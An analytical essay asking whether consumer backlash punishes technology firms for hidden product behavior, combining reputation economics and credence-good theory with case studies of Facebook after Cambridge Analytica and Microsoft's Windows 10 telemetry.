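# Does consumer backlash discipline technology firms over hidden product behavior?

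## How is the market supposed to punish a firm for hidden behavior?

Hidden product behavior is something a product does that matters to its users, that its maker did not clearly tell them about, and that they cannot easily see. Three examples came to light in the 2010s and angered many people. Facebook let outside developers collect data about users' friends. Microsoft's operating system sent the company telemetry, which is data on use and faults that software transmits automatically. Smart speakers from the makers of the main voice assistants uploaded recordings for employees to listen to.

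Backlash is public anger at a firm, whether or not anyone stops using its products. Market discipline is the loss of customers, revenue or firm value that makes misbehavior unprofitable. A firm can be front-page news for a month and lose almost no customers, in which case the anger does the firm little financial harm. How often backlash leads to discipline matters for policy, because regulators have less to do where customers reliably punish misconduct themselves. It also matters for AI assistants, since many of their users cannot tell when an answer is slanted or wrong.

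Open but unpopular decisions fall outside the definition of hidden behavior. Customers know immediately when a firm raises its price or drops a feature, so their reaction shows how much they mind the change, not whether they would have discovered it if the firm had hidden it. A successful revolt against a price rise is therefore weak evidence that customers would punish secret data collection. Breaches by outside attackers are also excluded, because the firm did not choose them and earned nothing from them. The usual complaint after a breach is that the firm was careless, whereas hidden behavior is a choice that firms are tempted to make because they usually profit from it.

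Hidden behavior can be hard to distinguish from disclosed behavior or a data breach. Behavior disclosed only deep in a privacy policy still counts as hidden, because few people would call that disclosure clear. When a platform gives outside developers generous access to data and then finds that one of them took more than users expected, the case somewhat resembles a breach, but it is better described as hidden behavior if the access was part of the design.

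### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) introduced the standard terms for what unhappy customers do. When a product gets worse, customers can leave it (exit) or complain to get it changed (voice). Exit is quick and anonymous, but a manager who sees sales fall has to guess why. Complaints give the reason, but they take effort, and a manager can ignore them.

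Managers heed customer complaints mostly because customers might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats both exit and voice as costly. In the model, an organization's leaders can prevent exit by choosing a suitable policy, and voice gives members a share of the surplus that everyone gains when members stay. If the model is roughly right, customers who plainly cannot leave have little bargaining power, however loudly they complain.

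Hirschman also described two ways exit can fail in a competitive market. If several firms share the same fault, their unhappy customers may switch from one to another, so each firm replaces the customers it loses with those leaving its rivals. No firm's total falls, and managers learn nothing from the departures. The customers who care most about quality also tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively had they stayed. Both problems look serious for data practices that a whole industry shares.

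### Reputation as something to lose

Losing customers hurts a firm only if it was making money on them. In the textbook competitive market it wasn't, because price equals cost, so a lost customer costs the seller nothing. Klein and Leffler (1981) built their account of honest dealing on this point in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assume that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty itself. They also assume that customers talk to one another at no cost, so if a firm cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next period and none of them ever buys from it again.

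Even under those conditions, which could hardly be more favorable to the customer, a firm selling at the competitive price always cheats if buyers will pay it for promised quality, because it has no future profit to forfeit. It stays honest only if the price sits far enough above its salvageable costs, meaning the costs it could recover by putting its assets to other uses. Write *H* for the profit an honest firm makes each period, *C* for the profit it would make in a single period of cheating, and *r* for the interest rate per period. Honesty forever is worth *H*/*r* today. Cheating is worth *C*/(1 + *r*), followed by nothing. Honesty wins when

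*C*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating for one period would be worthwhile only if it earned a firm more than 21 times its profit from an honest period. This is the best theoretical argument that markets are self-policing, and it is probably a good argument for many products.

Klein and Leffler acknowledge in a footnote that this protection depends heavily on the assumption about communication. If customers communicate imperfectly, if new customers keep arriving who never heard about the cheating, or if people forget, cheating brings a larger gain and preventing it requires a higher profit margin. They add that buyers must know which firm made what they bought; otherwise the damage from one firm's cheating falls on the whole industry. Software can easily violate this condition because it often contains components from companies whose names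 its users have never seen.

How much does slow learning matter? Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied sellers who can cut quality and pocket the savings before buyers catch on. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, contains a derivation short enough to follow by hand. A firm with a good name sells at price *p* a product that costs *c* to make. It could instead make the worst product the law allows, at cost *c*₀, sell it once at the old price and leave the market, for a profit of *p* − *c*₀. Shapiro calls this milking the reputation. Staying honest yields *p* − *c* in every period, which is worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *r*)/*r*. The two strategies break even at

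*p* = *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

The last term is the premium that customers must pay to keep the firm honest. Suppose the good product costs $10 to make, the worst legal one costs $6, and interest is 5% per period. The premium is then 20 cents. If buyers need ten periods to notice a cut in quality, the premium rises to about $2.52 under Shapiro's extension of the formula. If a cut has only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered in any period, the premium is $2.00. The working paper gives a safety feature as its example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase.

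In the same equation, a stricter legal minimum that raises *c*₀ from $6 to $8 halves the premium, because a firm saves less by cheating. Regulation therefore makes reputation cheaper to sustain in this model, although the two are often presented as rivals. It also removes products that some customers would have liked to buy. Even with a stricter minimum, reputation works only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag, which is the general result in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982).

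### Qualities that buyers cannot check

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers find out what they bought by using it. But buyers cannot judge many qualities even after using a product, and *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence" for these. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts credence goods with petrol, which buyers already know and know where to get, clothes, which they can inspect before paying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it.

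The classic credence goods are car repair and medicine. As Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who has lost a diseased one. In these cases the customer does not know what he needed, but economists also use the term when the customer knows what he wants and cannot tell whether he got it. Most hidden product behavior is of this second kind. The owner of a smart speaker wants private conversations to stay private, but a speaker that sends them to a team of reviewers plays music as well as one that does not.

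Markets do not necessarily fail here. Emons proves that honest market outcomes can exist even for credence goods, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the conditions under which the market deters fraud. But this work concerns experts who diagnose a problem and sell the cure, so the customer knows that a transaction took place and gets a bill, whereas nobody is billed for data collection. MacLeod, reviewing research on how people enforce incomplete contracts, finds that the efficiency of repeat purchase as a means of enforcement depends heavily on the characteristics of the good, and that better law would increase total output in many situations.

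Ordinary use of a product gives customers no warning of hidden behavior, so someone with unusual access or skill has to discover it. That could be a security researcher watching network traffic, a reporter with a source inside the company, an employee with a guilty conscience, or a regulator with the power to demand documents.

### Six links

The market can punish a firm for hidden behavior only if someone discovers it. Users must then hear about it, care, and have an alternative, and enough of them must leave that the firm loses more than it gained from the behavior.

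Hidden behavior is hardest to discover when it happens on the firm's own servers. An outside researcher can record what a device transmits, but the device holds no trace of what employees later do with the data. Even after the behavior is discovered, a week of heavy coverage in the technology press may never reach most of the product's owners or the people who buy it the next year.

People who hear about the hidden behavior may not react. Some judge it harmless, and others value the product more than what they lost. Quite a few had already assumed that every company does this sort of thing, so they learn nothing new. This last group is a problem for the theory because its members may dislike the practice intensely and still not respond to the news.

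Customers who mind the behavior need an acceptable alternative. There may be none, rivals may behave the same way, or customers may lose more in money, time and contacts by leaving than they gain. Even with a decent alternative, there is a free-rider problem. Each customer knows that one departure among ten million won't change anything. A customer who leaves also bears all the inconvenience, while any reform that follows benefits everyone, including those who stayed.

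Finally, the firm has to lose money when customers leave. That loss may be small, because those customers may be the ones the firm earned least from, or they may return after a few weeks.

These losses multiply. If half of all users hear the news, half of those care, a quarter of those who care have an acceptable rival to switch to, and half of that group switches, the firm loses only about 3% of its users, even though none of the fractions looks very small by itself.

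### The firm's arithmetic

A firm that thinks only about money can reduce all this to one inequality. Customers deter the behavior only if

chance of discovery × number of users × share who leave × lifetime margin > gain.

The lifetime margin is the profit the firm expects from one customer over the whole relationship. The share who leave includes only customers who leave because of the revelation, not those lost to normal churn (the share of customers who stop using or paying for a product in any given period).

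Suppose a hypothetical firm has 10 million users and earns $3 per user a year from a hidden behavior, or $30 million. Each year there is a 20% chance that someone exposes the behavior. If exposure drives away 3% of users for good, and each user is worth $200 over a lifetime, the firm loses 300,000 users and $60 million. At a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $12 million a year, which is less than the $30 million gain. Exposure would have to drive away 7.5% of users for the expected loss to equal the gain.

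This compares a yearly gain with a permanent loss, but the conclusion is the same over a longer period. With a 20% chance of exposure each year, the firm is exposed after five years on average. By then it has collected $150 million, and the scandal costs it $60 million.

The number of users multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. Per user, the firm gains $3 and faces an expected loss of 20% × 3% × $200, or $1.20. In the case Klein and Leffler describe, discovery is certain and every customer leaves, so the same firm would lose $200 to gain $3 and would not go ahead. Imperfect discovery and customers' reluctance to leave together reduce the expected loss by 99.4%.

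Temporary departures weaken the punishment much further. If the $200 arrives evenly over five years, a customer is worth $40 a year, or $10 for three months. If the 3% who leave all return within three months, the firm loses at most $10 on each of them.

| What happens | Expected loss per year | Share who must leave to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3% leave for good, 20% chance of discovery | $12 million | 7.5% |
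| 3% leave for good, 50% chance of discovery | $30 million | 3% |
| 3% leave for good, discovery certain | $60 million | 1.5% |
| 3% leave for three months, 20% chance of discovery | $0.6 million | No share is enough |

In the bottom row, every user leaves for three months, yet the expected loss is $20 million and the firm still comes out ahead. The exact figure depends on how long customers normally stay. If the $200 from each customer arrives over two years, a three-month absence costs the firm $25 per customer, and a boycott by 60% of users would offset the gain. A boycott that large is possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

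This sum omits several costs. To close the $18 million gap in the base case, the firm would have to expect a $90 million fine if exposed. Deterring 450,000 future customers worth $200 each would also close it, though this loss is easy to overlook because counts of departures exclude people who never sign up. Lawsuits, repairs, and users who stay but spend less would add to the cost of exposure. However, the executive who approves the behavior may be less deterred by these costs, having collected a bonus this year and left before the story breaks. The inequality therefore measures only the effect of customers leaving, and a firm that would profit from hidden behavior by that measure may still have good reasons to avoid it.

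### Why measurements disagree

The share of users who leave is the hardest of these numbers to pin down, and different methods can give very different figures for the same scandal. Surveys taken in the week of the news measure what people say they intend to do. Telling a pollster that one plans to delete an account takes no effort and expresses disapproval, while deleting it means losing photographs, contacts and habits. Stated intentions are therefore decent evidence that people are angry, but they probably overstate how many will leave.

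Usage records show what people did, but they also reflect events unrelated to the scandal. Use may dip in summer, or rise because the firm has just launched in a new country. The choice of measure also matters. If someone keeps an account but opens it half as often, the drop appears in the number of visits but not in the number of accounts.

Researchers try to separate the effect of a revelation from other changes by using a comparison group. A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If a firm's active users grow by 2% in the months after a revelation while those of similar firms grow by 6%, the estimated effect is a loss of 4 percentage points of growth, even though the firm's executives can truthfully say that its user base grew.

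The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the scandal, which nobody can observe directly. It also requires that the scandal not affect the comparison group, which is a strong assumption for technology firms. If the people who leave join a comparison firm of equal size, each of them counts twice, once as a loss and once as a rival's gain, and the estimate is too large. The estimate is too small if the scandal makes people suspicious of the whole industry, because the comparison firms then suffer too.

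## Did Facebook lose users or revenue after Cambridge Analytica?

In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, working with the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, offered Facebook users a personality quiz. About 270,000 people took it and gave the quiz app access to their profiles. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) describes how the app also copied their friends' names, pictures, birthdays, cities and page likes without the friends' consent. This produced up to 87 million records, or about 320 for each person who took the quiz. Cambridge Analytica used the records to build psychological profiles and target political advertising, particularly during the 2016 US presidential election.

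Facebook learned of the collection in late 2015. It banned the app but did not tell the people affected. *The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using data taken from millions of unwitting Facebook users, and hardly anyone reacted. The scandal began on March 17, 2018, when *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* published the account of a former Cambridge Analytica employee. By then the firm had worked for Donald Trump's winning campaign, which probably explains much of why the public reacted more strongly.

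Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data on, but the rules let an app collect data about its users' friends, and few users knew that. Facebook chose to stay silent after 2015. The data covered about 70 million Americans, nearly a third of the company's US users. If customers were ever going to leave a technology firm over hidden behavior, this was a likely case.

### Users and revenue

Facebook averages its daily users over the last month of each quarter. Its figure for the first quarter of 2018 therefore covers only March, and the news broke halfway through that month. June is the first month in the table that could show the full effect. The user numbers come from Facebook's (2019) investor slides. Most of the revenue figures come from its earnings releases for the first three quarters of 2019, which also give figures for the year before.

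| Quarter | Daily users, worldwide (millions) | US and Canada (millions) | Europe (millions) | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 1,401 | 184 | 277 | 13.0 | 47% |
| Q1 2018 | 1,449 | 185 | 282 | 12.0 | 49% |
| Q2 2018 | 1,471 | 185 | 279 | 13.2 | 42% |
| Q3 2018 | 1,495 | 185 | 278 | 13.7 | 33% |
| Q4 2018 | 1,523 | 186 | 282 | 16.9 | 30% |
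| Q1 2019 | 1,562 | 186 | 286 | 15.1 | 26% |
| Q2 2019 | 1,587 | 187 | 286 | 16.9 | 28% |
| Q3 2019 | 1,623 | 189 | 288 | 17.7 | 29% |

Facebook's worldwide number of daily users never fell. It reached 1.66 billion in December 2019, according to Facebook (2020), and advertising revenue for that quarter was 25% higher than a year before. But the worldwide total could rise even if Facebook lost users in rich countries, where it earns much more per user. Fortune (2019) attributed the growth at the end of 2018 mostly to India, Indonesia and the Philippines. In the last quarter of 2018, Facebook took in $34.86 per user in the US and Canada and $2.96 per user in Asia, so it needed about 12 new users in Asia to replace the revenue from one in the US or Canada.

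The regional columns show no such loss. In the US and Canada, the number of daily users stayed at 185 million for three quarters and then rose slightly. It grew by four million during 2017 but only two million during 2018. If the scandal caused the whole slowdown, Facebook ended 2018 with about two million fewer daily users, or roughly 1%, than it would otherwise have had. That estimate is probably too high, because the number had already slipped from 185 to 184 million in the last quarter of 2017, months before the news.

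Facebook did lose users in Europe, about four million between March and September 2018. The company blamed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's new privacy law, which took effect in May and required companies to ask users for fresh consent. Nobody outside the company can separate the law's effect from the scandal's. Even if the scandal caused the whole loss, it was under 2% of Facebook's European users, and new or returning users had offset it by the end of the year.

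The effect on revenue is less clear. Revenue rose by $13.0 billion in 2017, $15.2 billion in 2018 and $14.9 billion in 2019. These increases changed much less than the growth rate, which fell from 49% to 26% within a year of the news. A critic could reasonably see that fall as damage. In July 2018 Facebook's chief financial officer, David Wehner, warned analysts that growth would slow further for three reasons: exchange rates had moved against the company; it was promoting Stories, a format of short-lived posts that earned less from advertising; and it was giving users more choice over their privacy.

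Of the three, only the privacy choices are connected to the scandal, and the GDPR required some of them anyway. If these choices cost Facebook money, it was because the company could target fewer ads precisely at the users it still had. Advertisers, who provide about 98% of Facebook's revenue, mostly stayed, though a few, including Mozilla and Commerzbank, paused their campaigns in March 2018.

### The share price

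Investors at first expected the scandal to hurt Facebook more than it did. The shares closed at about $185 on the Friday before the story broke, fell 7% on the Monday and were down to about $152 by March 27, a loss of nearly a fifth. Then the company published its first-quarter results, which showed no exodus of users, and by the second week of May the shares had recovered the whole loss. They reached a record of about $217 on July 25, contrary to Schlackl and colleagues, who write that the price kept dropping for several months after the news.

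Facebook's stock fell 19% the next day, erasing about $120 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any American company. The timing fits Wehner's forecast of slower growth the previous evening much better than it fits Cambridge Analytica, which people often blame but which was by then four months old. The scandal contributed only to the extent that the new privacy choices did, and Wehner did not say how much of the slowdown came from them.

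The shares kept falling, to about $124 in December 2018, during a general decline in technology stocks. At the end of January 2019 they jumped more than 13% to about $168 after strong results, and Fortune (2019) reported that at least 17 analysts raised their price targets. The shares ended 2019 at about $205, 11% above their price before the scandal, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 17% over the same period. A gap of 6 percentage points over 21 months is well within the ordinary movement of a single stock, so it is weak evidence of lasting damage.

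### What users told pollsters

The poll that newspapers cited most often came from Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos, who questioned 2,194 American adults online between April 26 and 30, 2018. Press accounts disagree about the result. In some, a quarter of Facebook's users had deleted their accounts; in others, a quarter had cut back or left. Kahn and Ingram (2018), in *Three-quarters Facebook users as active or more since privacy scandal*, Reuters' own report, put three groups into that quarter: people who used Facebook less, people who had stopped and people who had deleted their accounts. MarTech's *Survey* gives the breakdown, which settles the matter:

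| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| I use it more | 26% |
| I haven't changed how much I use it | 49% |
| I use it less | 18% |
| I stopped using it but still have an account | 4% |
| I've deleted my account | 1% |
| I don't have an account | 2% |

About 1% of respondents had deleted their Facebook accounts, perhaps 20 people in a sample with 1,938 Facebook users. Another 4% said they had stopped using Facebook. More people reported using it more than reported using it less, although the question asked only about recent changes and did not mention the scandal. Of all adults, 64% said they used Facebook daily, down from 68% in a similar poll in late March. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 4-point drop could easily be chance.

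Fox News' *Considered deleting Facebook?* (2018) poll from the same month found that 43% of current users had thought about deleting their accounts to protect their privacy. Thinking about leaving was clearly far more common than leaving, but the two polls had different respondents and questions, so their figures don't give a precise ratio.

The Pew Research Center reported larger numbers from a survey in May and June 2018. Of adult Facebook users, 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the previous 12 months, 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones, and 54% said they had adjusted their privacy settings. Most of those 12 months came before the scandal. Deleting the app also leaves the account open, so the owner can still log in through a browser. A user who tightens privacy settings gives up nothing and may feel that the problem has gone away.

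Facebook lost 15 million American users by one widely quoted estimate, but nearly all of that decline happened too early for the Cambridge Analytica scandal to have caused it. The estimate came from Edison Research, a polling firm that surveys media habits every year. It found that 67% of Americans aged 12 and over used Facebook in early 2017, 62% in early 2018 and 61% in early 2019, and it completed the 2018 survey before the story broke. ComScore, which measures internet audiences, found that Facebook's US mobile audience was larger in April 2018 than a year earlier.

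### Fewer posts, and a record fall in sentiment

The analytics company Mixpanel estimated in 2019 that likes, shares and posts on Facebook had fallen by almost 20% since April 2018, the largest decline in any of the usage measures. The drop may reflect users punishing Facebook without leaving, but the series starts after the news broke, so it cannot show whether activity was already falling. People were also moving away from public posting for other reasons.

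The evidence for the second point comes from an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, brought against Facebook in 2020. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, won at trial. The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes a long shift from posting in public to sending private messages, often to small groups of friends. Smartphones and cheaper mobile data helped drive this shift, which would lower Mixpanel's numbers even if no one had heard of Cambridge Analytica.

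The same ruling made public some of Meta's own research. Meta regularly asks users whether they think Facebook cares about them, whether it is good for the world and how satisfied they are with it. The Cambridge Analytica scandal caused the biggest fall in these scores in the company's history. Yet Meta's researchers "fail[ed] to detect significant and consistent effects" of user sentiment on how often people posted, commented or liked things. They found no such effect on advertising revenue either.

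This study is probably the most informative single piece of evidence on Facebook, because the company can match what people say with what they do, and outsiders can't. But it covered sentiment in general and did not isolate the effect of the scandal. It also failed to detect an effect, which is weaker than proving that none exists, and the court's opinion doesn't include how small an effect the researchers could have detected.

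Meta also had a reason to play down the surveys in court, since the FTC was using the falling scores to argue that Meta's products had become worse. Meta's head of survey research testified that the surveys mostly measure brand reputation. The judge agreed, partly because the scores moved with events unrelated to the apps, rising, for example, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised much of his wealth to charity. They also varied widely between countries where the apps were identical.

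The FTC argued instead that users who are unhappy with a service but keep using it must have nowhere else to go. The court answered that users had several alternatives and were turning to them "in droves", mainly to the video services TikTok and YouTube. If the court is right, users did leave Facebook for other products in large numbers, but not when they were angriest with it. The ruling was about the market in 2025, so it cannot settle whether lock-in kept users on Facebook in 2018.

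### People whose own data was taken

In April 2018 Facebook put a link at the top of users' feeds to a page that told them whether the quiz app had taken their data. Schlackl and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. They surveyed American Facebook users on April 7 and 8, just before the notices appeared, and again from April 24 to 27. Of the 380 people who completed both surveys, 104 learned that the app had taken their data and 276 that it had not. The researchers compared how the two groups' answers changed between the surveys, a method called difference-in-differences.

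Relative to non-victims, victims' trust in Facebook fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, their intention to keep using it by 0.24, and their sense of belonging on the network by 0.36. The gap in feeling that Facebook had broken its side of the bargain widened by 0.58 points, mostly because that feeling faded among non-victims over the two weeks but not among victims. The fall in intention to keep using Facebook depended on the small group of victims who had logged into the quiz app themselves. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the 77 victims whose friends had exposed them.

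Six months later, 183 of the participants answered a third survey, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups. Victims scored slightly higher on intention to stay. The gap in the feeling of a broken bargain was still 0.31 points, more than half its original size, but with only 52 victims left in the sample, the estimates are too rough to show whether that gap was real or noise. The claim that the effects vanished is therefore better supported for trust, where the remaining estimate is slightly positive, than for the feeling of a broken bargain.

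These small numbers measure how much more people reacted when they learned that the scandal included them personally, not the effect of the scandal as a whole. Both groups had seen three weeks of headlines before the first survey, so the comparison cancels out any loss of trust they shared. If the news had lowered everyone's trust by a full point in March, the study would still have reported 0.23. The sample also excluded anyone who had deleted their account in March, and the surveys recorded intentions rather than use. The same researchers examined the role of switching costs in a second study, an experiment with an invented social network.

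Kim (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Digital Engagement*, compared people who were more and less exposed to the scandal itself and reached a very different result. Kim used a yearly South Korean household survey in which a nationally representative panel reports which services they use. The study compared how social network use changed from 2018 to 2022 among the 1,966 panelists who used Facebook in June 2017 and the 5,870 who did not. Relative to non-users, the Facebook users became 63 percentage points less likely to use Facebook and 32.5 points less likely to use any social network. They became 5 points more likely to use Instagram, which Facebook owned.

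A drop of 63 points would badly hurt any company, and Facebook's accounts show nothing like it. The way Kim formed the groups explains the discrepancy. Everyone in the first group used Facebook in 2017 and nobody in the second did, so use could only fall in the first group and rise in the second. Suppose that over the following years, with no scandal at all, an average of 40% of the first group were not using Facebook and 23% of the second group were. The method would still show a fall of 63 points, because it counts ordinary churn and sign-ups as damage from the scandal.

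Kim says the estimates are not causal and notes that the data contain only one year from before the scandal, which is not enough to check whether the groups were already moving apart. Two other results in the paper are evidence against a mass backlash. Facebook users' stated worry about privacy fell between 2017 and 2018, and people whose worry rose in one year were no less likely to use social networks in the next, although they did post less in online communities and buy fewer apps. The figure for social networks overall has the same weakness as the one for Facebook, because people who use only one network leave both categories when they quit it. The Korean study does suggest that some people became more cautious online, but the 63 points are nearly useless as an estimate of how many users Facebook lost to the scandal.

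Facebook's revenue and user numbers rose between May 2018 and January 2019, but surveys by Consumer Reports (2019) found a further clear decline in public trust in the company over the same period.

### The penalty and the changes to data access

Facebook lost far more money to regulators than to departing users. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty, then the largest any authority had imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. Facebook set aside $3.0 billion of it in the first quarter of 2019 (Facebook, 2020) and the rest in the second. The penalty equaled about 26 days of 2019 revenue, or nearly a quarter of 2018 profit.

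Facebook earned about $112 in revenue from each user in the US and Canada in 2018. To lose $5 billion in revenue from them, it would have had to lose about 45 million of those users for a year, or nearly one in five. No measure of its users shows a loss close to that size.

The penalty also covered conduct beyond Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had promised in a 2012 settlement with the FTC not to mislead users about who could see their information, and the agency charged it with breaking that promise. One charge was that when users restricted posts to their friends, the apps those friends used could still see the posts. Others concerned facial recognition and Facebook's use of phone numbers for advertising when users had supplied them for security. Without the earlier settlement, the FTC would have struggled to impose a large fine, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception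 of this kind.

Facebook's shares rose about 6% the day after the company told investors in April 2019 to expect a penalty of between $3 billion and $5 billion. The same announcement reported higher revenue than analysts had forecast, so the rise was not a reaction to the penalty itself, but investors evidently thought the company could afford it.

Facebook ended the access that Kogan used three years before the scandal caused a public outcry in 2018. In April 2014 it announced that new apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, and it gave existing apps a year to comply. Academic researchers had been warning about such apps since at least 2011. The change did not affect data that had already left the company.

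A second round of restrictions came within three weeks of the news. On March 21, 2018, Zuckerberg promised to investigate every app that had held large amounts of data before 2014, cut off apps that a user had not opened for three months, and reduce the data an app received when someone logged in. On April 4, Facebook restricted outside access to events, groups and pages, and disabled a feature that let strangers find a person by phone number or email address. The company also made it easier for people to download their own data. No law or court order compelled these steps. Facebook was not reacting to measured losses, because it did not yet have a full quarter of user numbers from after the news.

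Facebook more likely acted because it faced possible legislation and hearings in Congress, where Zuckerberg testified on April 10 and 11, and because it feared that users or advertisers might leave if it did nothing. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice (complaint) rather than exit (leaving), and it worked quickly. It is impossible to tell how much of its force came from the possibility of exit, because the same public anger put pressure on Congress, advertisers and Facebook at once.

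Facebook was free to loosen its 2018 restrictions, but the 2019 settlement made some of the supervision compulsory for 20 years. It requires the company to remove developers who fail to certify that they follow its data rules, review the privacy risks of new products before launch, and maintain a privacy committee of independent directors. Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance, and a false certification exposes him to civil and criminal penalties.

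## What made Microsoft change Windows 10 telemetry?

Facebook faced angry users, advertisers and legislators within the same few weeks, so it is hard to tell which of them made it change. The pressures on Microsoft are easier to separate because users began complaining as soon as it released Windows 10 in July 2015, 11 months before the first formal demand from a regulator.

### What the computers sent

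*Microsoft to obtain opt-in consent, enhance transparency for Windows 10 privacy settings* (2018), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes the "Get going fast" screen that people saw when they installed the first version of Windows 10. A prominent blue button accepted "Express settings", and a link in small type led to the individual choices. The express settings sent Microsoft browsing data, some location data, and contacts and calendar details to help it interpret speech and typing. They also set telemetry to Full, the highest of three levels.

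Users who opened the individual settings during installation could switch diagnostic data off, but this only lowered telemetry by one level, to Enhanced, which still collected data on how people used Windows and its apps. The screen did not mention this. Anyone who wanted Basic, the lowest level, had to finish the installation and then find the setting. Users of the Home and Pro editions could not turn telemetry off completely.

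The installation screen mentioned diagnostic data, so Microsoft could fairly say it had disclosed the telemetry. But few people would expect an "off" switch to leave most of the reporting on, or guess how much the highest level, Full, covered. By 2017 it included browsing history, search terms and, after a crash, possibly parts of the file the user had open.

Outsiders learned some of this by recording network traffic. In August 2015 Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica tested a computer with web search and the voice assistant Cortana switched off. When he searched the Start menu, the computer still contacted the internet and sent an identifier for the machine, according to the extract in Boing Boing (2015). Microsoft replied that no search queries left the computer, which matched what Bright saw. The Independent reports that the machine also sent data to a server apparently used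 for Microsoft's cloud storage, even if its owner had never signed up for the service. It adds that Bright found some of the other traffic "quite impenetrable".

Two years later, the Dutch data protection authority could learn little more from outside Microsoft. *Windows 10 Runs Afoul of Dutch Privacy Regulations* (Mackie, 2017) reports that the authority's researchers had to rely on temporary access to one of Microsoft's internal tools, which missed the data collected during installation and startup. They concluded that tracing the personal data was "impossible, even for technically advanced system operators". Telemetry is therefore close to a pure credence quality, since even experts could confirm that data was leaving the computer but could not read it.

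### Did anyone leave?

Microsoft's own counts of active devices rose throughout the dispute. Some of the figures below come from Microsoft's *Windows 10 Now Active on over 200 Million Devices* (2016) and *Windows 10* (2020). The rest come from Reisinger's *Microsoft Says Windows 10 is Really Popular* (2016), Mattermark's *Tracking Windows 10's Active Device Volume*, TechRadar's *Windows 10 is now on 800 million devices* and HotHardware's *Microsoft Announces Windows 10 Has Reached 900 Million Active Users Milestone*.

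| Date | Active devices (millions) | Average added per month since the previous count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 75 | – |
| October 2015 | 110 | 18 |
| January 2016 | 200 | 30 |
| September 2016 | 400 | 25 |
| May 2017 | 500 | 13 |
| November 2017 | 600 | 17 |
| September 2018 | 700 | 10 |
| March 2019 | 800 | 17 |
| September 2019 | 900 | 17 |
| March 2020 | 1,000 | 17 |

The number of Windows 10 devices grew most slowly in the ten months after November 2017, just after the Dutch authority announced that Windows 10 broke the law. But the Netherlands had only about four million of these devices, according to The Jakarta Post's *Dutch slam Windows 10 for breaking privacy laws* (2017). That was less than 1% of the total, so a Dutch backlash could not have caused the slowdown.

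These counts would probably have risen whatever Microsoft did with the data. Owners of Windows 7 and 8.1 could upgrade free until July 2016, and Hay (2017) recalls in *Microsoft's New Privacy Dashboard Helps Users Control Their Personal Data* that Microsoft's marketing chief later admitted the company had pushed them too hard. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 7 in January 2020, which gave the remaining owners a strong reason to move. The counts also include Xbox consoles and other non-PC devices.

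Market shares are a better test because they would show people moving to a rival. The research firm Net Applications put Windows at 91.3% of desktop computers in December 2015 and Apple's Macs at 7.0%, according to Digital Trends' *Windows 10 ends 2015 with less than 10 percent of the desktop*. By February 2020, Windows had 88.2% and Macs 9.4%, according to Borncity's *Operating System / Windows / Browser Share (Feb. 2020)* (2020). Linux, the free operating system that privacy advocates often recommend, had 1.8%, compared with at most 1.7% in December 2015.

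If telemetry had caused the whole decline, Microsoft would have lost about one Windows user in thirty over four years. The real loss from telemetry is almost certainly smaller, since people buy Macs for many reasons. The estimates are also noisy. The one for Linux rose from 1.4% to 1.8% in one month.

Some people may have objected to the telemetry by keeping an older version of Windows. Microsoft had hoped to have Windows 10 on a billion devices by 2018 but got there two years late. IT Pro's *Windows 10 hits one billion active devices* attributes the delay to the failure of Windows phones and to users who refused to leave Windows 7, which still ran on about a quarter of desktops in March 2020. Those users may have stayed because of privacy concerns, old hardware or slow company upgrades.

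The man whose complaint started the Canadian investigation went back to Windows 8.1 over the privacy settings, and Microsoft kept prompting him to upgrade again. He was still using Windows and still Microsoft's customer, so his switch would not have affected the market share of Windows as a whole. He may not have escaped the problem either, because critics were by then making similar accusations about older versions, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft accused of adding spy features to Windows 7, 8* (2015). For most owners, switching to another company's system would have meant replacing programs or the computer itself.

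### What complaints achieved before the regulators acted

Microsoft responded to its critics two months after the launch with *Privacy and Windows 10* (2015). It published more documentation, promised default settings better suited to teenagers in its parental controls, and said that enterprise customers would be able to disable telemetry later that year, though it "strongly" advised them not to. It didn't offer home users this option, and EFF, a digital rights group, still criticized the company for that in a later review of Windows 10. Complaints alone had therefore led Microsoft to explain its practices to everyone but to let only enterprise customers turn telemetry off.

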